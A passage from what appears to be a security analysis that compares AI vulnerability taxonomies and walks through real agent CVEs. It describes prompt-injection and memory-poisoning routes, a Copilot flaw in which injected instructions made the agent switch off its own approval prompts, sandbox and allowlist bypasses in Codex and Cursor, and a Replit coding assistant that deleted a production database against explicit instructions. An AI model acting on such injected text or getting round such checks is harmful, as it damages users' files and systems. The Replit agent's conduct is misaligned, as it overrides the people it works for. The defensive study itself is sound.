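But ASI06 describes poisoning, which implies an attacker. Aikido attributes long-term drift to repeated exposure to adversarial content. The published descriptions of ASI06 therefore fit poorly with the false permissions in the experiments by Cerruti and colleagues, which models created without an attacker.

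Insecure Inter-Agent Communication covers messages that agents exchange through direct connections, standard protocols or shared memory. Palo Alto Networks lists the missing protections as encryption, authentication and semantic validation, which checks a message's content as well as its format. Without them, attackers can alter messages, replay old ones or redirect an agent's goals.

The refund record resembles such a message because the assistant writes it and another program acts on it, although that program, the payment job, is not an agent. Encryption would keep outsiders from reading or changing the record in transit, and authentication would prove that the assistant wrote it. Neither would have helped, because the assistant did write the record and nobody altered it. Only semantic validation could have caught the false claim, and only if the payment job had an independent way to check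 the customer's identity.

Two more categories come close. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe Cascading Failures as false signals that spread through automated pipelines with growing effect, which would fit a wrongly set flag that triggers payments. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers a person's misplaced trust, as when someone approves an action after reading an agent's polished explanation, but the list has no equivalent category for a program that trusts an agent.

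OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which reports on an OWASP review of agent security. This makes sense if prompt injection is a cause and most of the categories describe the resulting failures. The mapping also means a team could file the same incident under goal hijacking, tool misuse or memory poisoning, depending on which stage it noticed.

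Some categories don't require an attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a 2025 incident at the coding platform Replit as an example of Rogue Agents. Help Net Security reports that a coding assistant there deleted a production database against explicit instructions, with no attacker involved. OWASP argues that such accidents and deliberate attacks depend on the same permissions, so the same people should deal with both, and this reasoning applies equally to the refund.

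### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy, often cited by its document number, AI 100-2. For generative AI, it first sorts attacks by four goals: disrupting the service (availability), making the system produce what the attacker wants (integrity), obtaining restricted information (privacy), and getting around the owner's limits on the system's use (misuse). Supply-chain attacks have an additional heading.

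The next division is by the attacker's capabilities. The four capabilities are control of some training data, query access to the model, control of documents or other resources that the model reads, and control of the model itself. A stranger who hides an instruction in a PDF controls a resource. This attack is indirect prompt injection, and if it leads to a false "verified" flag, its goal is an integrity violation.

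The NIST taxonomy groups attacks by goal first, so one attack can appear several times. Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) is listed under availability, integrity and privacy, while prompt injection in general is listed under all four goals. NIST has acknowledged an error on the page where the index of attacks begins in the report by Vassilev and colleagues, so anyone copying identifiers should check the planned correction.

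The named attack closest to planting a memory is knowledge base poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to a collection that the application searches. Researchers achieved several different aims with a single poisoned document in an attack called Phantom. A planted memory differs in that the model, rather than the attacker, writes the harmful entry, which may be worded like any other note the assistant has made.

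Vassilev and colleagues discuss applications that act on model output without human supervision, and agents that feed the results back to the model as new context. They treat both practices as reasons attacks succeed, but give neither its own attack identifier. They mention memory only as a feature that agents may have.

The taxonomy also excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. If the model set the flag by mistake, the taxonomy doesn't cover the refund. The customer's lie is harder to classify. She used query access to make the system misperform, which sounds like an integrity violation. But Vassilev and colleagues describe prompt injection as overriding the developer's instructions, and the assistant may have followed those instructions when it recorded what she told it.

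Some of their defensive advice would still have protected the shop. Because existing defences do not stop every injection, they suggest that developers design systems assuming that a model exposed to malicious input will produce malicious output. Developers can use several models with different permissions, or let models access untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. The taxonomy has no category for an application that lacks such protections, but it classifies attacks, so the omission is weak evidence that a weakness type is missing.

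### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS arranges techniques under tactics. A tactic is an adversary's goal at some stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. For example, in release 2026.07, MITRE (2026) defines the tactic "AI Model Access" as an adversary's attempt to gain some level of access to a model. A developer's mistake appears in this structure only as the opportunity that a technique uses.

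Techniques for agents are a recent addition. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes version 5.0.0, which had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. That version added AI Agent Context Poisoning, with the sub-techniques Memory and Thread. It was among 14 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE developed with the security company Zenity.

In context poisoning, an adversary manipulates the context that an agent's language model uses, to influence the agent's responses or actions over time. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* gives two routes. The adversary can prompt the model to add instructions or preferences to its memory, or can write messages in a conversation whose history the model will reread. These routes correspond to two kinds of model-generated state, stored memories and conversation history. MITRE's *Memory* explains that users can control the memory through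 ordinary requests such as "remember my preference for ...", so an adversary can control it through direct or indirect prompt injection.

This is the most specific description of planted state in any of the schemes, but it covers only context that a language model reads. The technique fits if the assistant stores a false approval and later reads it before paying. In the refund case, the shop's payment job contains no language model, so the false flag never becomes part of a model's context.

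MITRE also grades techniques by evidence. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a copy of MITRE's context-poisoning entry on the site insidejob, lists the technique as demonstrated and places it under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold. MITRE's current grade may differ.

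Two neighbouring ATLAS techniques cover earlier steps. In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an adversary puts content where an agent's tool will retrieve it. The content may carry an injected instruction or simply be false or misleading. The technique would therefore cover a PDF which states, without giving any instruction, that a clerk confirmed the customer's identity. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers changes to the tool itself, such as an altered description or hidden logic. It would apply if an attacker tampered with the connection to the shop's identity service.

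This arrangement helps defenders follow an attack step by step. MITRE (2026) used it to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries relied on. Blocking one of these techniques can stop an attack even if other flaws remain. ATLAS is a poor guide to the refund when there was no attack, because there are no attack steps to trace.

### One failure in every scheme

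Suppose a PDF attached to a support request contains a hidden instruction to remember that this customer has standing approval for refunds. The assistant stores the statement as a memory. A week later it reads the memory and pays a $480 refund that nobody approved. The table classifies each step according to the published definitions, though another analyst could reasonably classify some steps differently.

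| Scheme | Injected document | Stored false memory | Unauthorised refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-1427, prompt construction | CWE-1426, unvalidated output, if read broadly | Possibly an older entry on trust, such as CWE-807 |
| OWASP applications list (2026) | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection, which now covers persistence in memory; Vector and Embedding Weaknesses if the flaw is in the memory's search layer | Excessive Agency or Misinformation; Improper Output Handling if read broadly |
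| OWASP agentic list | Agent Goal Hijack | Memory and Context Poisoning | Tool Misuse and Exploitation; Cascading Failures if other systems act on the result |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection, through control of a resource | No separate entry; knowledge base poisoning is nearest | Integrity violation |
| MITRE ATLAS | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, with indirect prompt injection | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | The influence on the agent's actions that context poisoning aims at |

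Even the two OWASP lists divide this incident differently. The application list can treat the first two steps as one risk, prompt injection, while the agentic list has a separate category for the stored memory. An organisation that counted memory poisoning under the agentic list could not compare its total directly with figures based on the application list. The incident data behind the 2026 ranking has the same problem, because whoever classified a multi-stage incident had to decide which stage to count.

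A single label can also cover failures that need different repairs. Prompt injection includes both getting a chatbot to write a pirate poem and planting a false approval in memory. The first may need only a stricter input format, while the second needs a change in what a memory can authorise. Memory and Context Poisoning includes planted approvals, but Aikido's examples also include context leaking from one customer's session to another's, in which case every stored statement may be true. For NIST, a misleading summary and an unauthorised payment can both be integrity violations.

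OWASP publishes mappings between schemes. According to Invicti, an appendix to the 2026 list relates its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including CWE, ATLAS, the agentic list and two NIST documents on managing AI risk, but not NIST's AI 100-2. A larger crosswalk in OWASP's *Resources Library* connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to other frameworks. These mappings show which categories are related but not which step of a particular incident was the mistake, so an analyst who translates "Prompt Injection" into a CWE number still has to examine the code.

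The differences become clearer if the cause changes. Suppose the PDF is harmless and the assistant creates the false approval by misreading an old case note, but the memory and the refund are the same as before. Neither NIST's taxonomy nor ATLAS applies any longer, because there is no adversary. On the application list, the main label changes from Prompt Injection to Misinformation. On the agentic list, Memory and Context Poisoning becomes doubtful and Cascading Failures fits better. In CWE, the prompt-construction entry no longer applies, but whatever entry describes the unsafe reliance on the memory still does, and the fix for it is the same. The application must confirm the approval with a source that neither the customer nor the model can write to.

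## Documented cases in which an application trusted what its model produced

The refund example is invented, but vendors have published similar vulnerabilities in real products. Each entry below lists the state the model produced, who could influence it, which security decision relied on it, which CWE label the vulnerability received, and what the patch changed.

The best sources are the CVE record and the vendor's advisory, which describes a vulnerability and its fix. OpenAI and LangChain explain their mistakes, but Microsoft describes the Copilot flaw in one sentence, so the account of that case depends on outside companies.

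### Codex: a sandbox drawn around the model's choice of folder

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the programmer's own computer, where it edits files and runs commands such as `git` or a test suite. Because a bad command could damage anything else on the machine, Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's current product documentation, *Sandbox*, the usual mode for local work lets Codex read files, edit within the workspace and run routine commands inside the sandbox. It needs the user's approval to go further.

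Every command runs in a current working directory, or "cwd", which is the folder that relative file names start from. When the Codex model requests a command, it can specify this folder, which is useful because a test suite may only work from a particular subfolder.

According to OpenAI's advisory for CVE-2025-59532, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could also treat the model-generated directory as the sandbox's writable root, the folder within which commands may change files. That directory could be outside the folder where the user had started the session.

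Suppose Ana started Codex in `/home/ana/shop`, and the model output a command to run in `/home/ana`. Codex should have prevented the command from changing anything outside `shop`, but it could instead allow changes anywhere in `/home/ana`, including Ana's other projects and personal files. OpenAI describes the result as arbitrary file writes and command execution wherever the Codex process had permission. The flaw did not affect the separate restriction on network access.

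Moving the sandbox boundary probably undermined the approval step too. OpenAI treats the sandbox and approvals as different controls, but Codex asks for approval when a task needs to cross the sandbox boundary. Once the boundary had moved, a write to Ana's other projects would no longer cross it, so Codex probably would not have asked for approval.

According to the same documentation, users who want Codex to work in several folders can add writable folders in their settings. The bug therefore gave the model some of the control over which folders are writable that OpenAI meant the user to have.

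OpenAI's advisory doesn't identify who could influence the directory or mention prompt injection. Its severity score is based on an attacker with low privileges and a user who takes part only passively. The security company Miggo attributes the danger to malicious model output. The model chose the directory after reading the user's request and any files or tool results in its context, so whoever wrote any of that text might have influenced the choice. The model could also have picked an unsuitable folder by mistake, which would have moved the sandbox in the same way.

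GitHub classified CVE-2025-59532 as CWE-20, improper input validation, and gave it a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2025-59532 Detail*).

OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0 and in version 0.4.12 of the Codex extension for code editors. According to the advisory, Codex now "canonicalizes and validates" that the sandbox boundary comes from where the user started the session and not from the model. Canonicalising a path means converting it to a standard form, so that two dots or a link cannot disguise where it leads.

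Before the fix, the functions that started sandboxed commands on macOS and Linux accepted a single directory for both the command and the sandbox. Michael Bolin, the OpenAI developer who wrote the fix, explains in his commit message that the two "should be set independently" (*codex-linux-sandbox*, 2025). He separated them and added a test that Codex keeps them separate. As Miggo reads the patch, the model can still choose the command's directory, but the sandbox policy uses a trusted path from the user's session.

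After the patch, the path the model supplies no longer affects which files the command can alter. The model may still supply `/home/ana`, which was already a valid path before the fix, so the patch did not require the model to produce a better one.

OpenAI could instead have kept the single directory and rejected any value outside the user's starting folder. That would have been fairly ordinary input validation and would have fixed the same vulnerability, but it would also have blocked harmless commands that only read files elsewhere. Because this alternative existed, CWE-20 is a defensible label, even though the actual patch stopped relying on the model's value.

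Of the published cases, this one is most like the refund, because the application took a well-formed value from the model and used it to set a limit on the model. Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported the flaw, and OpenAI published its advisory on 19 September 2025, the day after Bolin's change.

### LangChain: response fields restored as trusted objects

LangChain is a framework for building applications on language models. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found CVE-2025-68664, cites about 847 million downloads of it.

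Programs often serialise objects in memory, converting them into text that can be stored or sent, and later deserialise that text to rebuild the objects. LangChain marks its serialised objects with a reserved key, `lc`. If its loading functions find that key, they may build an object; if not, they return ordinary data.

According to the advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the functions that write the text failed to escape ordinary dictionaries (collections of named values) that contained the reserved key. If outside data included such a dictionary, LangChain wrote it out unchanged and later restored it as if it were one of its own objects.

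An attack on a LangChain application could come through a model's response, which has fields for details such as metadata as well as the text of the answer. LangChain's maintainers identify these extra fields as the most common route for an attack, because someone can control them through prompt injection. The framework then serialises and restores the fields during normal operations. The advisory lists twelve ways an application could be vulnerable, including older versions of event streaming, message history and certain caches. In several of them, the developer never calls the loading functions directly.

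LangChain used the restored data to decide whether to treat a dictionary as data or build an object from it, and whether to fill in a value from environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives from the system around it. Developers often keep passwords and access keys there. Before the patch, the loading functions read these secrets by default, so an attacker could extract them. An attacker could also create objects that contacted a server or used files as soon as they were created.

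The loading functions already allowed only objects from approved packages, so an attacker could not create arbitrary ones. Cyata found that an attacker could run arbitrary code if the application later rendered a template from a restored object, but had not confirmed a way to do it through loading alone.

This case involves trust in origin as well as a missing escape. LangChain treated an object containing the reserved key as one it had produced, and a model response could include that key. The maintainers warn that an application is vulnerable if it trusts its own serialised output when a user or model can control data in it. Cyata makes a similar point, that an application may restore data that it treats as its own safe output. The shop's payment job has the same problem with its stored flag.

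The reserved key has a special meaning to the loading functions, so a developer can find the problem by searching the value for that key. Inspecting `"identity_verified": true` would not reveal the problem, because it contains no such special element.

GitHub's advisory rates the flaw critical and labels it CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data. That label refers to loading objects, but the coding error was a missing escape in the code that saves them. Cyata's researcher recalls that the flaw was harder to find because he was examining the loading code.

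The patch, in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81, changed both steps. LangChain now wraps any ordinary dictionary that contains the reserved key, so the loading functions no longer treat it as an object. This is neutralisation in the usual sense. The maintainers also narrowed the default list of objects that an application can restore, turned off automatic loading of secrets, and blocked a template format that can execute code. These new defaults limit the damage from untrusted data even if another escape is missing.

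LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665. OSV lists it under the same label and attributes it to the same cause, a failure to escape the reserved key. The maintainers fixed it in versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of the core package and versions 0.3.37 and 1.2.3 of the main package.

### GitHub Copilot: an agent that could change its own approval settings

Microsoft attributes CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in the code-editor assistant GitHub Copilot, to improper neutralisation of special elements used in a command, which lets an unauthorised attacker execute code on the user's machine. MITRE's record lists the flaw as CWE-77, command injection, with a severity of 7.8.

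According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, Copilot could modify project files without the user's approval, and attackers could exploit this by putting instructions in source code. The attack targeted `.vscode/settings.json`, which stores a project's editor settings. Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability* reports that the attack switched on what it calls Copilot's "YOLO mode", in which the assistant acts without asking for confirmation.

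On this account, the state is the settings file, and the security decision is whether to ask the user before Copilot acts. The editor treats the file as a record of what the user wants. But if Copilot can write to the file without permission, anyone who contributed source code that Copilot read could have caused Copilot to change the settings.

The new setting would be as valid as one the user typed, so it contains no special element to neutralise. CWE-77 fits the final consequence better, since the attacker ends up running commands. MITRE also advises, under CWE-1426, using CWE-77 for most prompt-injection cases, though that advice concerns the attack more than the settings file.

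The evidence for this case is weaker than for Codex, because the claim about approval settings comes from a security company and the trade press. The sources also name different products. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. Cyber Security News names Visual Studio Code, a separate editor, which the `.vscode` folder belongs to. The two products may have shared the flaw, but the version range alone doesn't establish that.

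*CVE-2025-53773 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft's advisory, states that customers must take action to resolve the problem. For Visual Studio 2022, that means installing version 17.14.12 or later. The version number doesn't show whether Microsoft made Copilot ask before editing settings, stopped the editor from trusting a project's approval setting, or did something else. Asking before each edit would protect the settings file from Copilot, whereas ignoring the project's approval setting would also help if someone else had altered the file.

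### Cursor: approved commands in an altered environment

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In its Auto-Run Mode, the agent can run commands without asking each time, and the user can limit it to an allowlist of commands. CVE-2026-22708 describes a way to bypass that allowlist.

The agent sends its commands to a shell, the program that interprets what someone types into a terminal. Most commands start a separate program, but the shell carries out some commands, called built-ins, itself. Some built-ins change environment variables, which other programs read when they run. For example, a variable might specify which program another program should use to display text.

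Before version 2.3, certain built-ins could run without being on the allowlist or approved by the user, according to MITRE's CVE record. Through direct or indirect prompt injection, an attacker could have the agent set, change or remove environment variables that influenced trusted commands. A Docker blog post about the case gives the example of a developer who approves `git branch`, an everyday command that lists versions of a project, and thereby runs the attacker's code. The attacker's text could arrive in a README file, a dependency or a comment on an issue.

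The model-generated state here is the environment variables that the agent's earlier commands left behind. Whether `git branch` was safe to allow depended on those variables, because a command's environment affects what it does. Whoever approved the command presumably assumed an ordinary environment.

The Cursor case fits the working label less neatly than Codex, where one value caused the whole problem. Cursor did not apply its allowlist to built-ins, so the agent could change the variables without permission. That gap explains how the attack began, but the damage came from a later command, which was permitted. The flaw could still be seen as just a gap in the allowlist, because the later approval would have been sound if the agent had needed permission to change the variables.

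Its labels reflect the same uncertainty. Genevois Informatique's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) lists six:

- CWE-15, external control of a system or configuration setting
- CWE-269, improper privilege management
- CWE-74, the general entry for injection
- CWE-77, command injection
- CWE-78, operating-system command injection
- CWE-94, code injection

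Four of the six labels on the Cursor record are for injection. CWE-15 is the closest match for the altered environment. It would describe Copilot's settings file at least as well, but Microsoft did not use it there. With this many labels, a reader cannot tell which mistake Cursor considered the root cause.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3. The public description includes no details of the fix, so it is unclear whether Cursor now checks built-ins, resets the environment before a trusted command, or both. Docker credits researchers at Pillar Security with the disclosure on 14 January 2026. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its assessment that day.

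### Mattermost: an address chosen by the model

CWE-1426 covers unvalidated model output, so records with that label are a good place to look for more cases. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three such records, and one has enough detail to compare with the other cases.

In CVE-2025-31363, Mattermost, a workplace chat platform with an AI plugin, failed to restrict the domains that the model could request to contact. A logged-in user could perform a prompt injection in the plugin's tool for Jira, a work-tracking system, and extract data from a server that the victim could reach. The model-generated state was the address in the request, which the plugin relied on to decide where to connect. Mattermost rated the severity low, at 3.0, and advised users to upgrade to version 10.6.0, 10.5.1, 10.4.3 or 9.11.10. The description suggests that the fix restricts domains, but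 Mattermost's record doesn't explain how.

This is a borderline case. As with Codex, the application failed to limit a choice it left to the model. But a program can check an address against a list of permitted domains without knowing who supplied it, which isn't possible for the refund flag.

The other two records are less useful. In CVE-2025-62453, Microsoft reports that improper validation of AI output in Copilot and Visual Studio Code lets an authorised attacker bypass a security feature. The description doesn't identify the output or the feature, though the flaw sounds like a trust failure. Microsoft labelled it CWE-1426 and CWE-693 (protection mechanism failure) and fixed it in version 1.105.0. CVE-2025-55074 is also labelled CWE-1426, but its description doesn't mention model output. It concerns missing access permissions in Mattermost's Agents plugin, which let users discover when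 others had read a channel. Mattermost fixed the flaw in versions 11.0.0, 10.11.4 and 10.5.12.

### Contrast cases: output that reached a browser or a shell

Applications can also mishandle model output without treating it as a decision made by a trusted party. In the two cases below, the output was dangerous because of what another program would do with the text.

The first case is the ChatGPT interface that MITRE cites under CWE-1426, where a script in the model's answer could run in a reader's browser. It matches NVD's *CVE-2024-3402 Detail*, which concerns version 20240121 of the open-source project ChuanhuChatGPT. In this stored flaw, the application saved the harmful text and could later deliver it to other people, whose browser sessions an attacker might take over.

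The saved answer is model-generated state, and anyone who could steer the model's answers could presumably influence it. But the application did not use the answer to grant permissions or set limits, so escaping the text would have been enough to prevent the vulnerability.

INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3402* (2024) classifies the flaw as cross-site scripting (CWE-79) with a severity of 5.4. MITRE describes the same flaw as a chain in which unvalidated output (CWE-1426) leads to cross-site scripting, but the record lists only CWE-79. OpenCVE (2024) lists no vendor fix to compare with the others.

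The second contrast is CVE-2026-2256 in MS-Agent, ModelScope's framework for building agents. Its Shell tool runs operating-system commands that the agent sends. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, explains that the tool first checks each command against a denylist of patterns for forbidden commands. An attacker could write a harmful command that matched none of the patterns.

The attacker could be anyone who wrote content that the agent processes, such as a document to summarise or code to analyse. If that content contained a harmful command, the agent might forward it to the tool, which would run it. The command is the model-generated state, and the security decision is whether to allow it.

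MS-Agent is closer to the main cases than ChuanhuChatGPT is, because it made a security decision about model output. However, its developers already treated that output as suspect. Its denylist checked the commands themselves but missed some dangerous ones, whereas in Codex the directory the model supplied helped determine the limits that the sandbox enforced. A stricter filter could have stopped more attacks on MS-Agent, although CERT/CC considers denylist filtering insufficient to prevent command injection.

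Sources classify the flaw in ModelScope's ms-agent differently. Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command* lists it as CWE-77, command injection. The CVE record, as shown in Lutra Security's *Command injection vulnerability in ModelScope's ms-agent* (2026), lists it as CWE-94, code injection, although the record's text describes it as command injection. Checkmarx gives it a severity score of 6.5, while BeyondMachines' *Critical MS-Agent Vulnerability Allows Full System Takeover via AI Prompt Injection* gives it 9.8. BeyondMachines reported that no patch existed when it published its advisory, and recommended disabling the Shell tool or replacing the denylist with a strict allowlist until one appeared.

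### The answers side by side

The table leaves out the two CWE-1426 records that lack the necessary detail. "Inferred" means the vendor did not state the answer, but it follows from how the product worked.

| Case | State the model produced | Who could influence it | Security decision that relied on it | CWE label | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, CVE-2025-59532 | Working directory for a command | The user, authors of text the model read, or the model by mistake (inferred) | Which files a command could change | CWE-20 | The sandbox boundary now comes from the user's starting folder |
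| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | Extra fields in a model response | Anyone able to inject a prompt | Whether to restore data as an object and fill in secrets | CWE-502 | LangChain escapes the reserved key and has stricter loading defaults |
| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Project settings file, according to Wiz | Authors of source code that Copilot read | Whether to ask the user before acting | CWE-77 | Fixed in Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12, with no public description of the change |
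| Cursor, CVE-2026-22708 | Environment variables | Authors of text the agent read | Whether a trusted command could run | CWE-15, 74, 77, 78, 94 and 269 | Fixed in 2.3, with no public description of the change |
| Mattermost, CVE-2025-31363 | Address to contact | A logged-in user able to inject a prompt | Which servers the plugin could contact | CWE-1426 | Restricts domains (inferred) |
| ChuanhuChatGPT, CVE-2024-3402 (contrast) | Text of an answer | Anyone able to steer the answer (inferred) | None, because the browser ran a script in the text | CWE-79 | No vendor fix listed |
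| MS-Agent, CVE-2026-2256 (contrast) | Shell command | Authors of content the agent processed | Whether the command passed a denylist | CWE-94 in the CVE record, CWE-77 from Checkmarx | No patch when BeyondMachines reported the flaw |

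## The view that these are ordinary injection and validation failures

The most conservative position is that none of these cases needs a new name. On this view, a language model is one more component that passes data to the next. Outsiders can influence its output, so the application should treat that output as untrusted input. Failing to do so is a mistake that weakness catalogues described long before language models existed.

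The wording of CWE supports this position. MITRE's definition of command injection (CWE-77) refers to outside data as "externally-influenced input from an upstream component". The definition does not require this component to be a browser or a person, so a model qualifies whenever an outsider can steer its output. The entry for server-side request forgery (CWE-918) covers a server that receives an address from an upstream component and fetches it without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes where it should. That describes the Mattermost plugin well, although its record has the AI label CWE-1426. On the conservative view, the Mattermost flaw was request forgery, and the model only passed along the address.

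### Second-order injection

In its research note on CWE-1426, MITRE compares model output to second-order SQL injection, in which malicious text causes harm only after the application has stored it and read it back. SQL is the language used to send commands to most databases. Suppose the shop lets customers choose a username, and its administrator's account is called `admin`.

1. An attacker registers as `admin'--`. The registration code uses a parameterised query, so the database stores the name exactly as typed, with the quotation mark and dashes. Nothing has gone wrong yet.
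2. The attacker logs in and asks to change the password. The application reads the username `admin'--` back from the database.
3. The developer thought of that value as the shop's own data, so the code pastes it into a new command: `UPDATE users SET password = 'x' WHERE username = 'admin'--'`.
4. The attacker's quotation mark ends the username early, and in many databases the two dashes turn the rest of the line into a comment. The database changes the administrator's password, and the attacker can now log in as the administrator.

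The mistake is in the third step. A stricter check at registration might have caught this name, but it might also have rejected a customer called O'Brien. The dependable fix is to use a parameterised query the second time as well, so that the stored name is treated as a value wherever it came from.

The ChuanhuChatGPT case worked in nearly the same way, except that the script was in a saved answer instead of a username. The LangChain case is an even closer match, because LangChain read back its own stored text and rebuilt parts of it as trusted objects.

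The comparison is imperfect because a database returns the same characters it stored, while a model generates new ones. Filtering incoming text is therefore even less useful with a model, but the conservative fix doesn't rely on filtering. It requires the developer to make the value safe at the point where the next component interprets it.

The refund fits this pattern only in part. As with the username, the application trusts the record too much when it reads it back from storage. But the username did harm because a quotation mark changed the structure of a command, and the refund flag doesn't change any structure. If the refund is an ordinary failure, then, it is a failure of input validation rather than injection.

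### How much CWE-20 can cover

MITRE's *CWE-20* defines improper input validation as receiving input or data without correctly checking that it has the properties needed to process it safely and correctly. The scope of this definition depends on which properties count. The entry lists basic properties such as size, type and syntax, then consistency between fields and conformance to business rules, and finally "authenticity, ownership, or other attestations about the input", such as a cryptographic signature that proves where the data came from.

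The refund fits that wording because the payment job never checked who had set the flag. One could equally call the missing check a business rule, because the shop pays refunds only to customers whose identity it has confirmed. MITRE's example of breaking a business rule is entering "boat", a valid string of letters, in a field that should contain a colour.

The entry's advice is equally broad. According to the entry, developers should assume that all input is malicious, and untrusted data can enter directly or indirectly through places that include environment variables, file names and databases. This would cover the variables that Cursor's agent changed and the folder that the Codex model chose. Developers should also repeat on the server any security check that a program on the user's machine has made, because an attacker can alter values after the check. A shop that accepted the assistant's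 claim about identity skipped a similar second check.

An alternative arrangement of the catalogue, which MITRE calls "Seven Pernicious Kingdoms", makes external control of a configuration setting (CWE-15) a child of CWE-20. Even the Cursor label that looked least like injection is therefore a kind of poor validation under that arrangement.

The CWE-20 entry supports the broad reading, so GitHub had grounds for choosing it for Codex. But the entry also gives reasons to doubt that reading. In the main tree, MITRE lists a separate class, insufficient verification of data authenticity (CWE-345), as a peer of CWE-20. If checking authenticity were simply part of validating input, CWE-345 would belong under CWE-20.

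MITRE also discourages analysts from assigning CWE-20 to real vulnerabilities. According to its mapping guidance, people commonly misuse the entry in reports with little information, when a more specific entry would fit. Following that guidance means looking at the children of CWE-20. Version 4.20 lists nine in the main tree:

- six concern a property of the input itself, namely its quantities, its positions or offsets, its syntax, its type, its internal consistency, and different forms that mean the same thing
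- one concerns validating too early
- one concerns misusing a validation framework
- one concerns the arguments of function hooks, which are places where other code can step into a program's operation

None of these entries concerns who supplied the value. The refund record would pass all six checks on the input, and the other three entries don't apply to it. An analyst who accepts that the refund is a case of poor validation, and then follows the instruction to choose a more specific entry, will find none on this branch that fits.

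In an older version of the entry, reproduced in CVE Find's *CWE-20 Detail*, MITRE warned that "input validation" means very different things to different people. The `identity_verified` field reasonably fits MITRE's example of a weakness that gives an attacker control over an input the attacker should not be able to provide at all.

If "required property" includes everything an application ought to have known before acting, then CWE-20 fits nearly every security failure and gives a developer very little information about any of them. For example, a service that pays anyone on request could be said to have failed to validate that the request came from an authorised person, yet CWE lists missing authorisation as a separate class (CWE-862). A defender of the conservative view can avoid this problem by limiting what counts as a "required property", but most sensible limits would exclude the refund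 from CWE-20.

### AI systems as software systems

The conservative view also draws on the more general argument that AI systems are software, so their makers have the same duty as other software makers to build security into their products. Two references that MITRE lists for its AI view set out this reasoning in their titles. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* is an August 2023 post by Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. *AI Systems Are Software Systems*, by Spring, is from the programme of VulnCon 2026, a conference on vulnerability management.

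If AI systems are software, then catalogues of software mistakes apply to them, and it is reasonable to expect anyone proposing a new entry to show what the existing ones miss. But this doesn't settle which entry applies or whether the list is complete. For example, CWE needed an entry for cross-site scripting even though web applications are also software.

This view is supported by MITRE's observation that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. MITRE connects this with how much AI software comes from repositories of code that uses AI components. Researchers who examine such code will naturally find its usual bugs. The observation is therefore good evidence about what people have reported so far, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody was looking for.

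Hashemi Natanzi and Tang reach a similar conclusion in their 2026 survey of language-model vulnerabilities. They argue that many of the practical failures arise from "familiar systems problems", although people often treat these failures as mysterious properties of neural networks. They name six such problems: weak input validation, confused-deputy behaviour, excessive privilege, insecure supply chains, insufficient logging and missing incident response plans. They consider the interface new because a single passage of natural language can contain a user's request, unreliable evidence and an instruction at once.

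The survey supports the claim that the refund is an old kind of mistake, but does not establish which kind. Validation is only one of the six problems, and two of the others, confused-deputy behaviour and excessive privilege, concern who may use which powers. The survey also does not report how many failures fall under each heading.

### What the old labels let people reuse

The conservative view appeals to teams that have to ship a fix largely because it is practical. Many code scanners use taint analysis, which follows data from a source an outsider controls to an operation where it could do harm. A team can add the model's response to the list of sources and keep its other rules. The scanner will then flag a response that reaches a web page without escaping, or one that is used to build a database command. Developers who learned to use parameterised queries for web forms already know the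 fix.

The method works less well for the refund, because the dangerous operation is an ordinary comparison. The payment job tests whether a field is true. Programs contain thousands of such tests, and no general rule identifies the ones that release money. The shop could write its own rule for the payment job, but somebody would first have to notice that the field mattered.

MITRE can also extend existing CWE entries to cover AI. When it published CWE-1426, it added an example to the command injection entry, CWE-77. According to the AI security company Robust Intelligence (2024), the example shows how someone can manipulate AI output to achieve command injection. Developers who read CWE-77 for other reasons now see the AI case too.

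New labels do harm if they separate records that belong together. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposed a database in which every AI vulnerability would receive an "AI-CVE" number and an "AI-CWE" for its weakness type. Its records would also describe the model, the root cause, the impact and the affected products. Much of that detail would be useful, but the Codex flaw might then have two numbers and two weakness types. If it were recorded only in the new database, someone counting sandbox failures in ordinary CVE data could miss it.

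This objection is much stronger against a second catalogue than against a new CWE entry. MITRE could list misplaced trust in model output as a child of an older weakness, and anyone compiling statistics could add its cases to the parent's.

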